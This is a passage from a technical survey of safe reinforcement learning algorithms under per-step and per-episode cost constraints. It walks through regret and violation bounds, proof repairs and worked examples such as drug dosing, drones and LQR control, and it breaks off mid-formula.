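The regret proof mishandles the estimated values. A bandit learner fits its estimates to rewards and costs it has observed, but in value iteration the learner fits them partly to V̂ₕ₊₁, which it has calculated from the same data. If several patients happen to recover quickly after entering some state, the learner overestimates the value of that state and then uses this estimate to judge the actions that led to it. The standard confidence bound requires the errors to average out to zero, and they no longer do.

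A covering argument handles this dependence. The standard bound holds for any value function chosen before the data arrive, so the proof uses a finite list of functions, fixed in advance, such that every V̂ₕ₊₁ the algorithm could produce is very close to one on the list. Applying the bound to all of them at once requires a larger β, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length.

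The list can be enormous because its size enters the bound only through the square root of its logarithm. Without a safety limit, the weights and the exploration matrix determine V̂, which takes about d + d² numbers. For d = 5 that is 30 numbers, and allowing 100 values for each gives a list of 10⁶⁰ functions. The square root of the logarithm of 10⁶⁰ is only about 12. This factor grows like d, whereas the confidence radius for directly observed costs grows like √d. This is why the regret bound contains d³ under the root, compared with d² for a linear bandit.

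Without a safety limit, a list of Q̂ functions is enough, because if two of them differ by at most 0.01 for every action, their maxima over the same actions also differ by at most 0.01. SLUCB-QVI, however, takes the maximum over a certified set that changes with the data, so the same Q̂ can lead to different values. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* that Amani and colleagues used the unconstrained argument for this step, which makes their regret proof incorrect. The safety guarantee does not depend on this step, because it needs only the confidence set for the costs, which the learner observes directly.

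Their repair compares two value functions, V₁ and V₂, through a third, V₃, which uses the reward estimates of V₁ and the certified set of V₂. V₂ and V₃ take their maxima over the same actions, so the old argument bounds the difference between them. V₁ and V₃ differ only in their certified sets, and the proof uses star-convexity to bound the effect of that difference. Suppose c₀ = 0 for simplicity. If the two upper cost bounds differ by at most Δ, an action certified for V₁ has an upper cost bound of at most τ + Δ under the estimates for V₃. Moving the action toward x₀, to a fraction τ/(τ + Δ) of its original distance, lowers that bound to τ. Every action certified for V₁ therefore has a nearby substitute certified for V₃, so the values can differ only slightly.

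In the dose example, an upper bound of 0.6 on μ allows a dose of 0.5, and an upper bound of 0.61 allows 0.492. With a small safety margin, the same change in the estimates has a larger effect on the certified set, so the list has to be finer. In the corrected version the regret is of order

(1 + 1/(τ − c₀))·√(log(1/(τ − c₀))·d³H⁴K),

up to other logarithms. The term log(1/(τ − c₀)) was missing before. It matters little in practice. With d = 5, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.2 raises the confidence radius for the values by about 6%.

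Roknilamouki and colleagues prove this bound for a slightly modified algorithm that also uses separate radii for values and costs. SLUCB-QVI uses the same radius, β, for both, which is more cautious than necessary because a much smaller radius is enough for the costs. Using separate radii reduces the part of the bound that depends on the safety margin by a factor of order √d·H, which is about 7 for d = 5 and H = 3.

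### When an obstacle leaves a gap

The repair fails if the action set has gaps. Suppose the drug comes only in doses up to 1/3 or from 2/3 to 1. If the upper bound on μ is 0.45, the largest dose the learner can certify is 2/3. Raising the bound to 0.451 lowers that dose to 1/3 and halves the benefit.

With many states, there may be too many value functions to list. Roknilamouki and colleagues give an example with this dose set in which side effects are s times as strong for a patient in state s. As the estimate of μ rises, the larger doses become unavailable in the highest states first, then in the others one at a time. Each change produces a clearly different value function, so the list needs at least as many functions as there are states. If there are infinitely many states, no finite list is enough. The covering argument therefore fails, but this doesn't show that SLUCB-QVI would have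 high regret on such a problem.

A driver approaching a junction faces a gap of this kind. The driver can slow down and let another car pass, or accelerate and merge ahead of it, but any speed in between would cause a collision. To allow for such cases, Roknilamouki and colleagues replace star-convexity with what they call the Local Point Assumption. It has two parts:

- Around the known safe action, the learner can make small changes in every direction. More precisely, all feature vectors within a distance ε are available, apart from those that no linear MDP allows because the transition probabilities would not add up to 1.
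- Near the limit there are no gaps. Any action with a cost between τ − ι and τ can be moved back towards the safe action until its cost is τ − ι, and all the actions on the way are available.

Elsewhere the action set can have any shape. Suppose a standard dose of 0.2 is known to be safe, and the drug is available in doses from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.4 upwards. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, all doses from 0.4 to 0.6 are available and have costs within 0.1 of the limit, so the assumption holds with ι = 0.1 despite the gap between 0.3 and 0.4. If the only dose above 0.3 were 0.6, its cost would equal the limit and no dose would have a cost just below it, so the assumption would fail for every ι.

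The first part rules out some problems that star-convexity allows. A dose of zero cannot serve as the known safe action, because there are no negative doses to try. The learner must also be able to vary its actions in every direction in every state. Roknilamouki and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is not always weaker than star-convexity.

Their algorithm, NCS-LSVI, begins like Safe-LUCB, by playing random actions for K′ episodes at a distance ε from the safe action, with ε small enough that all of them are safe. Because costs are linear, the data also reduce uncertainty about actions on the far side of a gap, which SafeOpt's learner could not reach by extending its certified set. After this phase, every action with a cost of at most τ − ι is certified with high probability. Later changes in the estimates can affect only actions near the limit, and the second part of the assumption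 guarantees that those actions have close substitutes, so the covering argument works again.

Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret bound grows with K as it does in the star-convex case, with up to H added for each exploratory episode. There are on the order of 1/(ε²ι²) such episodes, so halving ι makes the first phase four times as long. The length of Safe-LUCB's exploration phase depends on its safety gap in the same way, but that phase ends when the algorithm can certify the best action, whereas NCS-LSVI explores until its certified set is stable enough for the proof.

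Roknilamouki and colleagues tested NCS-LSVI in a simulation of the junction, with three steps per episode. A pre-trained module blocked the speeds that would cause a collision, and the learner had to find out how to stay in its lane. The car never left its lane, whether the first phase lasted 1, 300 or 2,000 episodes. With 2,000, regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. The paper gives a total of 1,000 episodes, which cannot apply to that run. The learner also succeeded without a first phase when the other car was absent, because the action set is then star-convex.

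These results are encouraging, but the first phase was much shorter than the theorem requires. With the paper's d = 6 and ε = 0.1, one condition on K′ requires at least 19,000 episodes and the other more than a million. The learner also never had to discover the obstacle, because the module was already programmed with which speeds to block.

### Learning without a safe action in each state

Requiring a known safe action for every state is a strong assumption when there are many states. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, assume only that each state has some safe action, which the learner doesn't know. The learner then can't avoid violations, so their algorithm, LSVI-AE (for "aggressive exploration"), is designed to keep the total violation small. They argue that trying risky actions early makes the rest of the run safer, whereas SLUCB-QVI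 explores cautiously.

LSVI-AE is optimistic about both reward and cost, like DOSS. It calculates a lower confidence bound on each action's cost and plays the action that maximises

Q̂ₕ(s, x) − Z·max(lower bound on the cost of x − τ, 0).

Actions in the possible set have a lower bound of at most τ, so they incur no penalty. For other actions, the penalty is Z times the amount by which the lower bound exceeds τ. The factor Z rises with every violation at that step of the episode, and is never less than about k in episode k. For example, suppose H = 3 and the lower bound on an action's cost exceeds τ by 0.1. In episode 10 the penalty may be only about 1, so the learner might still choose the action if its estimated value is high. By episode 100 the penalty is at least about 10, and no estimated value is above 3, so the learner will avoid the action. From then on LSVI-AE behaves almost like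 DOSS, which chooses only actions in the possible set.

Z never decreases, so safe rounds cannot offset earlier violations. In the more common primal-dual methods, a safe round reduces the penalty, so those methods suit limits on a total across rounds but not limits on each action.

The bound on total violation has two parts. The first comes from the penalty, which keeps the lower bound on the chosen action's cost from exceeding τ by more than about H/k in episode k. Over all steps and episodes, this adds up to at most 2H²·log K, about 166 for H = 3 and K = 10,000. The second part is the difference between the true costs and their lower bounds, which grows like √K. Wei and colleagues state the total violation for linear costs as H√(dK), up to logarithms, but the confidence radius in their proof contains another √d, so the proof gives Hd√K. For H = 1, this matches the d√T bound for DOSS.

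The stated regret is √(d³H⁴K), up to logarithms. It has no factor κ because the learner doesn't have to make up for a best action missing from its certified set. But the comparison with SLUCB-QVI is not entirely fair, because extra reward from unsafe actions can cancel losses in other episodes in LSVI-AE's regret. DOSS counts such rewards as zero.

The regret proof also needs a covering argument, and the published one appears to be incomplete. The value V̂ now depends on which action the penalty leads the learner to choose. The proof treats two nearly identical sets of estimates as if they always led to actions with similar features. But Wei and colleagues assume a finite set of actions, so a small change in the estimates can switch the choice to a very different action, much as a gap in the doses does. The violation bound doesn't depend on this step, provided the estimated values stay between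 0 and H.

Wei and colleagues show that for any algorithm, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least of order Hd√(HK) and its expected total violation is at least of order √(HK). LSVI-AE's dependence on K is therefore the best possible, but its dependence on d and H could still improve. As in one-step problems, the violation bound contains √K because noisy measurements cannot locate the limit exactly.

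The method also works when costs are not linear in the features, as long as rewards and transitions are. The learner then estimates costs with a Gaussian process, as in SafeOpt. Total violation is of order Hγ√K, where γ again measures how much the observations can reveal about the cost function. Wei and colleagues assume that the RKHS norm of this function is at most 1. Fiedler and colleagues' objection that engineers rarely know such a bound applies here too, although a wrong bound would now cause more violations than expected instead of invalidating a guarantee of no violations.

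LSVI-AE was tested on another version of Frozen Lake, with 15 steps per episode and 1,000 episodes. Each of the 400 combinations of square and move had its own feature, so trying one gave no information about whether any other was safe. This is the multi-step equivalent of the unrelated pills, for which no method can guarantee zero violations. LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as an unconstrained algorithm, with far fewer violations. A primal-dual method, which let safe steps offset unsafe ones, learned little and was better than the unconstrained algorithm only in having fewer violations.

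## Actions that can lead to unsafe states

SLUCB-QVI and NCS-LSVI assume that every state has a known safe action. An action that meets the limit now then can't make the limit impossible to meet later, so to stay safe the learner only has to check each action's immediate cost, not the state it leads to. Many real systems have states with no safe action, such as when a car has entered a bend so fast that it will leave the road whatever the driver does.

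Suppose a survey drone has three states, and the limit on each action's cost is τ = 0.3:

| State | Action | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near base | Survey the coast | 0.1 | Near base |
| Near base | Survey the island | 0.1 | Out at sea |
| Out at sea | Fly on or turn back | 0.1 | Battery flat |
| Battery flat | Any | 1 | None |

The island survey earns a reward of 1 and the coast survey earns 0.5, so a learner that checks only immediate costs sends the drone to the island. The second action also stays within the limit, whichever way the drone flies. At the third step, the battery is flat and the drone comes down in the water.

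To prevent this, the learner has to reason backwards from states that have no safe action. A flat battery is one such state, and both actions out at sea lead to it, so the learner must also avoid being out at sea. That rules out the island survey, even though its own cost is only 0.1.

### Certifying actions from the last step backwards

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) applies this reasoning to unknown costs. In its model, the cost depends on the state, the action and the next state, and the learner observes it with noise. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a next state for which this cost exceeds τ. A state is unsafe if all its actions are unsafe.

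Shi and colleagues' rule forbids any action that could lead to a state that breaks the limit, however small the chance, so it is stricter than a limit on expected cost. In Frozen Lake, for example, RSLUCB-QVI lets the agent walk past a dangerous square despite the risk of slipping onto it. Shi and colleagues' rule forbids this if stepping on the square breaks the limit.

Under their definition, whether a state is unsafe depends only on the next step. In the drone example, a flat battery counts as unsafe but being out at sea does not, because both actions there cost 0.1. Shi and colleagues therefore require the learner's whole policy to stay inside a safe subgraph, a set of states and actions that contains every state the policy could reach and in which every possible transition meets the limit.

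The learner needs two kinds of knowledge at the start:

- For every action, it knows which next states are possible, though not how likely they are. If it overlooked a possible next state, it could end up somewhere unsafe. If it wrongly included an unsafe one, it might never try the best action.
- It knows one safe subgraph, such as the coast surveys, and the cost of one transition in it at each step. This takes the place of SLUCB-QVI's known safe action in every state.

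The algorithm, LSVI-NEW, first explores inside the known subgraph. Before each later episode it computes an upper bound on the cost of every transition, in the same way as LC-LUCB, and then works backwards from the last step. It certifies an action if

1. the upper cost bound is at most τ for every possible next state, and
2. every possible next state is itself certified for the following step.

A state is certified if it has at least one certified action. By induction, a drone that takes only certified actions always has another certified action available. Shi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, where the designer chooses p, no transition breaks the limit at any step of any episode.

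As in SLUCB-QVI, costs observed in some states help the learner certify actions in other states. Suppose the drone gets a larger battery, so that it can turn back from the sea at a true cost of 0.25. While the estimate of that cost is 0.25 ± 0.1, the learner cannot certify turning back, so it cannot certify the island survey either. Coast surveys in similar wind may narrow the estimate to 0.25 ± 0.04. This lowers the upper bound to 0.29, and the learner can then certify both turning back and the island survey.

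### What looking ahead adds to the regret

The same example shows why SLUCB-QVI's wider reward intervals are not enough here. Even if the cost of the flight to the island is known exactly, the learner may have to avoid that flight because of uncertainty about the flight home. LSVI-NEW therefore adds three bonuses to its estimated values to reflect uncertainty about the costs of the action itself, of later steps, and of the first step, which determines which states the drone can reach.

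The usual proof of optimism also fails. It compares the estimated and true values of the same state, but the best policy may visit states that the learner has not yet certified. Shi and colleagues instead compare the best policy's states with similar ones that the learner can reach. They assume star-convexity, and also that similar safe actions earn similar rewards and lead to similar later states. Without the second assumption, a slightly different heading could take the drone to an entirely different place, so learning a course close to the best one would be of little use.

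The regret bound is of order

d^(3/2)·H³·√K/Δ,

up to logarithms. This is the order of the bound that Amani and colleagues state for SLUCB-QVI, where only actions can be unsafe, except that the margin Δ is smaller. It equals τ minus the highest known cost in the safe subgraph, minus a bound on how much an action's cost can vary with the next state. If τ is 0.5, the highest known cost is 0.2 and the variation is 0.1, then Δ is 0.2. With a variation of 0.3 or more, the bound no longer applies.

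The covering mistake in the SLUCB-QVI proof should not arise here. Shi and colleagues use a linear mixture MDP, in which the transition probabilities are linear in joint features of the state, action and next state. The learner can then fit each episode's data to the value function it computed before that episode, so the target does not depend on the noise in those data.

Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound of max(dH√K/(16√2), H/(24Δ²)). For d = 5, H = 3 and K = 10,000, the second term, which depends on the margin Δ, is larger only if Δ is below about 0.04. As with LC-LUCB, the lower bound doesn't show that the margin has to multiply √K.

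The theorem also requires very long runs. It sets the initial exploration at 4βD√T·log(d/p) episodes, where β is the confidence radius and D bounds the size of the features. With the same d, H and K, p = 0.05, and favourable values of β = 3 and D = 1, exploration takes up about 9,600 of the 10,000 episodes. The main text reports no experiments. The backward certification would also require a lot of computation when there are many states.

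### Keeping a moving system within its limits

Engineers face the same problem with machines whose state changes continuously. The standard model is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which keeps a system close to a target, such as a drone hovering in the wind. The state s is the deviation from the target, and it changes according to

sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Bxₜ + wₜ,

where xₜ is the action, wₜ is random noise, and the learner doesn't know the matrices A and B. It tries to minimise the sum of sₜᵀQsₜ + xₜᵀRxₜ, which penalises deviations and control effort. This operating cost takes the place of the reward. Safety is a separate matter: the state and action must satisfy linear limits at every time, such as a maximum height or a maximum thrust.

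There are no episodes, so the learner cannot start again from a safe state. Switching from one safe controller to another can therefore be dangerous. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem. Suppose sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − xₜ + wₜ with noise of at most 0.6 in either direction, and the limits are 3 for the state and 1 for the action. A gentle controller, x = 0.2s, lets the state drift as far as 3, while a strong one, x = 0.9s, keeps it within 0.67. Neither needs an action above 0.6, so either is safe if the learner uses it from the start. But if the learner switches from the gentle controller to the strong one when the state is 3, the next action is 2.7, which exceeds the limit of 1.

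Li and colleagues avoid this by changing the policy slowly and tightening the limits slightly to allow for the changes. Their algorithm's regret is of order T^(2/3) compared with the best safe linear controller, one whose action is a fixed multiple of the state. With high probability over the learner's estimates, all limits hold for every sequence of disturbances. This guarantee requires bounded noise.

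With Gaussian noise, no controller can keep the state within fixed limits forever. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the limit is 4, even a controller that returned the expected state to zero at every step would have about a 3% chance of exceeding the limit over 1,000 steps and a 96% chance over 100,000. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, therefore limit the expected next state, which excludes the newest noise. They achieve regret of order √T while meeting this limit throughout the run with high probability, but only when the state and the action are single numbers. No algorithm can do better than √T in general, since that is the best rate even without limits.

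Their benchmark is also more demanding. For example, suppose a room's temperature deviation follows sₜ₊₁ = 0.8sₜ + xₜ + wₜ, and the expected next deviation must be at most 1 in either direction. If the noise wₜ is Gaussian, the only safe linear controller is x = −0.8s, which cancels every deviation. A truncated linear controller can do nothing while the deviation is below 1.25 and, above that, correct only as much as the limit requires.

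A truncated controller also makes the system easier to learn. If the action is always the same multiple of the state, the learner can estimate only their combined effect from the data. Truncation breaks this fixed ratio whenever the limit changes the action. Schiffer and Janson use this to split the problem into two cases, one where the limits are tight enough to speed up learning and one where they are so loose that the problem is almost unconstrained.

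### Exploring around a safe controller

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) obtains √T regret for systems of any dimension with Gaussian noise. Each constraint has the form aᵀzₜ ≤ τ, where zₜ contains the state and the action, and must hold at each time with probability at least 1 − δ.

The learner starts with a known linear controller that stabilises the system and, with that probability, meets every limit by a margin of ε. Later actions are additions to this controller, so "doing nothing" means using it unchanged. The controller has the same role as the known safe action in LC-LUCB.

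For the first stretch, of order √T steps, the learner adds random actions of a fixed size c. Their effects accumulate because each one also influences later states, but in a stable system they fade. If a disturbance shrinks to at most κ²(1 − γ)ⁱ of its size after i steps, and S bounds the size of the system matrices, all past exploration together shifts the state by at most κ²Sc/γ. Hutchinson and colleagues set

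c = γε/(Dκ²S²),

where D bounds the length of the vectors a. The shift in the state then changes the limited quantity by no more than ε.

In the room example, let the noise have a standard deviation of 1 and require the deviation to be at most 3 with 95% probability. If the learner does nothing, the deviation stays below 2.74 with that probability, so ε is about 0.26. With κ = D = 1 and γ = 0.2, the formula gives c ≈ 0.03. Estimating the effect of such small actions with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 steps, but the theorem requires over 360 million steps of exploration with these values.

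After this phase, the learner plans in terms of the covariance matrix Σ of the state and action, which describes how widely they vary. In the long run a linear controller produces a Gaussian distribution centred at zero, so the limit is equivalent to

aᵀΣa ≤ τ²/q²,

where q is the (1 − δ) quantile of the standard normal distribution, about 1.64 for δ = 0.05. The expected operating cost is linear in Σ too. Choosing Σ is therefore much like choosing an action in a linear bandit, except that the unknown matrices A and B determine which choices are achievable.

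Hutchinson and colleagues first find the lowest-cost Σ that meets the limits and could be achievable given the data. This optimistic plan may be unsafe, so the learner mixes it with the covariance of the safe controller, just as S-COLTS scales an action back towards x₀. Suppose the heating power may exceed 1 at most 5% of the time, which limits its variance to 0.37. The optimistic plan has a variance of 0.37, plus an allowance of 0.10 for model error. The safe controller adds no heating and has an allowance of 0.05. The learner can then move about 76% of the way from the safe plan to the optimistic one.

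The learner still has to avoid the problem of switching controllers, so it moves towards each new plan in steps of order 1/√T. When it chooses a plan, it ignores the data from about the last log T steps. Without this delay, the controller would depend on the same recent noise as the state, and the Gaussian calculation would no longer be exact.

### Each limit at each time

Regret of order √T matches the best possible rate and improves on the T^(2/3) of Li and colleagues for systems of several dimensions. But the guarantee is different, because Hutchinson and colleagues bound the probability of breaking each limit at each time, which is weaker than guaranteeing no violation over the whole run. With δ = 0.05, a run of 10,000 steps could break a single limit 500 times on average.

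Dividing δ by the number of steps T to strengthen the guarantee, as in High-Probability Constrained UCB, may not work here. The constants in the regret bound and the minimum run length both grow polynomially with 1/δ, so a δ proportional to 1/T can make the bound grow faster than √T or make the required run longer than T. The initial controller must also satisfy the constraint at the smaller δ. In the room example, a 5% chance of any violation in 10,000 steps would mean δ = 0.000005, and at that δ doing nothing would satisfy a limit of about 7.4, but not 3.

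### How far safe exploration can go

Shi and colleagues assume that the learner knows each action's possible next states. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study a learner that must narrow down these possibilities from data. Their environment is deterministic, and the state must stay within its safety limits forever.

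The learner starts with a model that gives, for each state and action, a set of possible next states that includes the true one. It uses this model to compute the feasible zone, the largest set of state-action pairs in which every state is within the limits and every possible next state has at least one action that is also in the zone. The more uncertain the model, the smaller the zone, because more actions might lead to an unsafe state. The learner can collect data only inside the zone, so a small zone also limits how much it can improve the model.

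Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it narrow the possibilities outside it. They assume a Lipschitz constant L for the system, which limits how much the outcome can change when the action changes. Suppose a robot stands at position 5, with a cliff at 9, and can stop safely from any position up to 8.5. A push of 1 moves it to 6.2. If L = 2, a push of 2 takes it to 8.2 at most, so that push joins the zone. The robot tries it and lands at 7.3. A push of 3 could then take it as far as 9.3, so the learner can't allow it, even if the robot would land safely at 8.4.

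If no other data narrow that range, exploration ends there. Yang and colleagues call this an equilibrium, meaning that the zone is the largest the model allows and more data from the zone would not make the model more precise. Their algorithm, SEE (safe equilibrium exploration), reaches it by alternately updating the zone and the model. The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less precise, but the final zone can be smaller than the true safe zone, much as SafeOpt can fail to reach some safe actions.

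SEE violated no constraints in three simulated control tasks. It found the whole truly feasible zone for a simple system with a position and a velocity, 96% of it for a vehicle avoiding an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum result may be partly due to an approximation, which SEE uses because finding the most precise model exactly is NP-hard. Even the approximate method has to go through every combination of state and action, and there are 6,355 combinations in the simplest task.

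The results depend heavily on L. In the simplest task, where the true value is 1.73, SEE found the whole zone with L = 1.9 but only about 1% of it with L = 2. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until exploration makes progress, but never below the true value. An engineer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop. Progress doesn't show that the chosen value is safe, because the zone also grows when L is too low.

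## A limit on the expected cost of each episode

For some risks only the total over an episode matters, so a limit on every step is stricter than necessary. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a short time but must not drain its battery. A weaker rule requires the policy chosen before each episode to have an expected total cost of at most τ over the H steps. Low-cost steps can then offset high-cost steps in the same episode. The limit must hold in every episode with high probability, so an episode with an expected cost below τ cannot make up for one above it.

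Lucky episodes can also offset unlucky ones, so a drone could satisfy the limit and still drain its battery on some flights. Suppose a policy leads to one of two equally likely paths, with total costs of 0 and 0.5, and τ is 0.3. The expected cost is 0.25, so the learner may use this policy in every episode. Over 1,000 episodes, about 500 will then exceed τ by 0.2, and none counts as a violation.

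The rule therefore suits costs that do little harm in any single episode, such as how often a car brakes sharply. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) caution in *DOPE* that it may be unacceptable elsewhere. For example, a power system could meet the limit on average and still spend a small part of the time in states that trip its breakers.

### Choosing frequencies instead of actions

Suppose a patient in the two-visit example can receive only a full dose or none. A dose of 0.6 then becomes a 60% chance of a full dose, with the same expected benefit, side effects and chance of recovery. Under a limit of 0.3 per visit, the best policy earns 1.42 at an expected total cost of 0.432.

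Now suppose the limit applies only to the total, and τ is 0.432. Early treatment is worth more because it also helps patients recover. The best policy gives a full dose to 86.4% of patients at the first visit and to nobody at the second. It earns 1.58 at the same expected total cost, but the expected cost of the first visit is 0.432, above 0.3.

A learner cannot find this policy by working backwards from the last step, because what it can afford at the second visit depends on what it spent at the first. The best policy may also have to randomise, as it does here. The standard solution is a linear programme whose variables are frequencies. Let wₕ(s, x) be the probability that the patient is in state s at step h and receives action x. The programme is to maximise

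Σ wₕ(s, x)·rₕ(s, x)

subject to

- Σ wₕ(s, x)·cₕ(s, x) ≤ τ,
- Σₓ wₕ(s, x) = Σ Pₕ₋₁(s | s′, x′)·wₕ₋₁(s′, x′) for every state s and every step after the first,
- Σₓ w₁(s, x) = 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others, and
- wₕ(s, x) ≥ 0.

The second condition requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there. In the example, the solution has w₁(ill, full dose) = 0.864 and w₁(ill, no dose) = 0.136. At the second visit, 28% of patients are still ill and 72% are well, and none of them receives a dose. The learner converts the frequencies back into a policy by dividing wₕ(s, x) by the total for state s at step h.

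As with OPLB's lotteries, the action set does not have to be star-convex, because the learner can mix two policies by tossing a coin before the episode to decide which to follow.

### OptPess-LP

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the learner knows one policy π₀ whose expected total cost c₀ is below τ. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step. Once that count reaches n, its estimates of the reward, the cost and each transition probability are within β = √(Z/n) of the truth, where Z is a logarithmic term.

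The learner then overestimates the cost of that action by adding (1 + HS)β to its estimate, where S is the number of states. The first β covers the error in the cost itself, and HSβ covers the error in the transitions, because each of the S probabilities could be wrong by β and reaching the wrong state could raise the total cost by as much as H.

Early on, even π₀ looks unsafe under these inflated costs. The learner plays π₀ for as long as its overestimated cost is at least (τ + c₀)/2, halfway between its true cost and the limit. After that, it solves the linear programme in each episode with the estimated transitions, the inflated costs and optimistic rewards. The bonus added to each reward is α_r·β, with

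α_r = 1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/(τ − c₀).

The argument for this value is the same as for LC-LUCB, but applied to mixtures of π₀ and the best safe policy. H replaces 1 − r₀ because the reward of a whole episode can be lost, and the factor is 4 instead of 2 because the fallback rule guarantees only half of the safety margin.

With high probability, no policy exceeds the limit in any episode, and regret is of order

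H³·√(S³AK)/(τ − c₀) + H⁵S³A/min{(τ − c₀)², τ − c₀},

up to logarithms, where A is the number of actions. The second term comes mainly from the episodes spent on π₀.

That term can dominate for a long time. In the two-visit example, if the safe policy is to treat nobody, then c₀ = 0. With two states and two steps, α_r is about 98. For a run of 100,000 patients with δ = 0.05, the fallback rule would withhold the drug from roughly the first 59,000, even if every estimate were exact.

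Liu and colleagues also give a method, OptPess-PrimalDual, for a learner that knows such a policy exists and knows its expected cost, but not which policy it is. The method lowers the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√k in episode k, and raises a penalty on cost whenever its cost estimate exceeds the lowered limit. They prove that violation stays below a constant regardless of the number of episodes. But they measure violation as the sum of signed differences from τ, so later, cautious episodes can offset earlier unsafe ones, and the constant does not bound the total amount by which unsafe episodes exceed τ.

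### DOPE

Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept choosing the safe policy for very long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, is optimistic about the transitions as well as the rewards. Where OptPess-LP uses its estimated transition probabilities, DOPE lets the programme choose any probabilities in the confidence set. To do this, it replaces wₕ(s, x) with variables zₕ(s, x, s′) that also record the next state, and requires

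|zₕ(s, x, s′) − P̂ₕ(s′ | s, x)·Σᵧ zₕ(s, x, y)| ≤ βₕ(s, x, s′)·Σᵧ zₕ(s, x, y).

Here P̂ is the estimated probability, β is its radius and y runs over all next states. The problem stays linear, but the number of variables grows from SAH to S²AH.

With this freedom, the programme could choose probabilities under which the costly states are unlikely. DOPE therefore adds H times the sum of the transition radii to each cost. This addition covers the largest difference between the expected cost under the chosen probabilities and under the true ones, so the policy is also safe in reality.

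DOPE plays π₀ for a number of episodes fixed in advance, of order S²AH⁴/(τ − c₀)². Its regret is of order

H³S·√(AK)/(τ − c₀),

which improves on OptPess-LP by a factor of √S. The improvement appears to come from DOPE's narrower radii, which shrink when a transition probability is close to 0 or 1, and not from the extra optimism. The case for the extra optimism therefore rests on the experiments. (According to Zuo and Stradi, a later version called DOPE+ improves the dependence on the length of the episode.)

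In one experiment, a wireless base station streams media to a device whose buffer holds up to 20 packets. At each of ten steps, the station uses either a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. The goal is to keep the buffer from running empty, but the station may use the fast service for only five steps per episode on average. The known safe policy uses it for one step.

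Over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP exceeded the limit. DOPE's regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes, K, at first and later at a rate of about √K. OptPess-LP had not yet explored enough for its regret to grow more slowly. OptCMDP, which uses optimistic estimates of costs too, had the lowest regret but exceeded the limit substantially. Giving DOPE a less conservative safe policy reduced its regret only slightly.

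Even for this small problem, the formula for the first phase gives about 550,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The extended programme needs 8,820 variables, compared with 420 for the ordinary one.

### When there are too many states to list

Neither programme is practical with a very large number of states, because each has variables for every state. In a linear MDP, values can be estimated without listing the states, but Kitamura and colleagues identify two further obstacles. The first is how to represent the safe policy. LC-LUCB represents its known safe action as a vector with a known cost, so that action is certified as safe from the start and stays so. A policy in a multi-step problem is a rule that assigns actions to states, and it generally cannot be represented by a single vector.

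The bandit algorithm OPLB-SP solves the one-step version of this problem. Like OPLB, it limits the average cost of a lottery over actions, but it estimates the safe policy's cost as it would any other policy's. It plays the safe policy until the confidence interval for that policy's cost has a half-width of at most (τ − c₀)/2. The interval's upper bound can exceed the true cost by at most two half-widths, so the bound is then at most τ and the safe policy is certified. This takes about d²/(τ − c₀)² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. After that, the algorithm plays the certified lottery with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

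The safe policy then appears in the proof, as part of a mixture with the best policy. Suppose the safety margin is 0.2, and the half-widths are 0.05 for the safe policy and 0.1 for the best one. A mixture that follows the best policy a third of the time is certified, because its upper cost bound is at most

(2/3)·(τ − 0.2 + 0.1) + (1/3)·(τ + 0.2) = τ.

The proof uses this mixture only to establish optimism, as in the proof for LC-LUCB, so the learner never has to compute or play it. The regret is of order √(d³K)/(τ − c₀) + d²/(τ − c₀)².

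The second obstacle is finding the best certified policy in a multi-step problem without a linear programme. A common alternative subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, solves the resulting problem without the cost limit, and adjusts λ. This works when the values are exact, because exact values are linear in the frequencies. But value iteration has to clip estimates to their possible range, and the clipped values are no longer linear.

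The full algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, uses a softmax policy instead. In each state, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp((optimistic value of reward + λ·cautious value of safety)/κ),

where safety is a quantity that must stay above a minimum, and κ is a small constant. Suppose two actions have reward values of 1.0 and 0.8 and safety values of 0.2 and 0.5, and κ is 0.1. With λ = 0, the learner takes the first action 88% of the time. With λ = 1, it takes the second 73% of the time.

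Before each episode, the learner looks for the smallest λ whose policy it can certify. If it can certify λ = 0, it uses that. If even the largest permitted λ fails, it plays the safe policy for the whole episode. Otherwise it repeatedly halves the interval between a value of λ that fails and one that works. The cautious estimate of safety can change extremely fast with λ, by a factor of order (KH)^H, but about 45 halvings offset that factor when K = 10,000 and H = 3. With the softmax, a small change in the estimates changes the action probabilities only slightly, which the proof's covering argument for linear MDPs requires.

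Kitamura and colleagues prove that every policy is safe with high probability and that regret is of order

√(d⁵H⁸K)/(τ − c₀),

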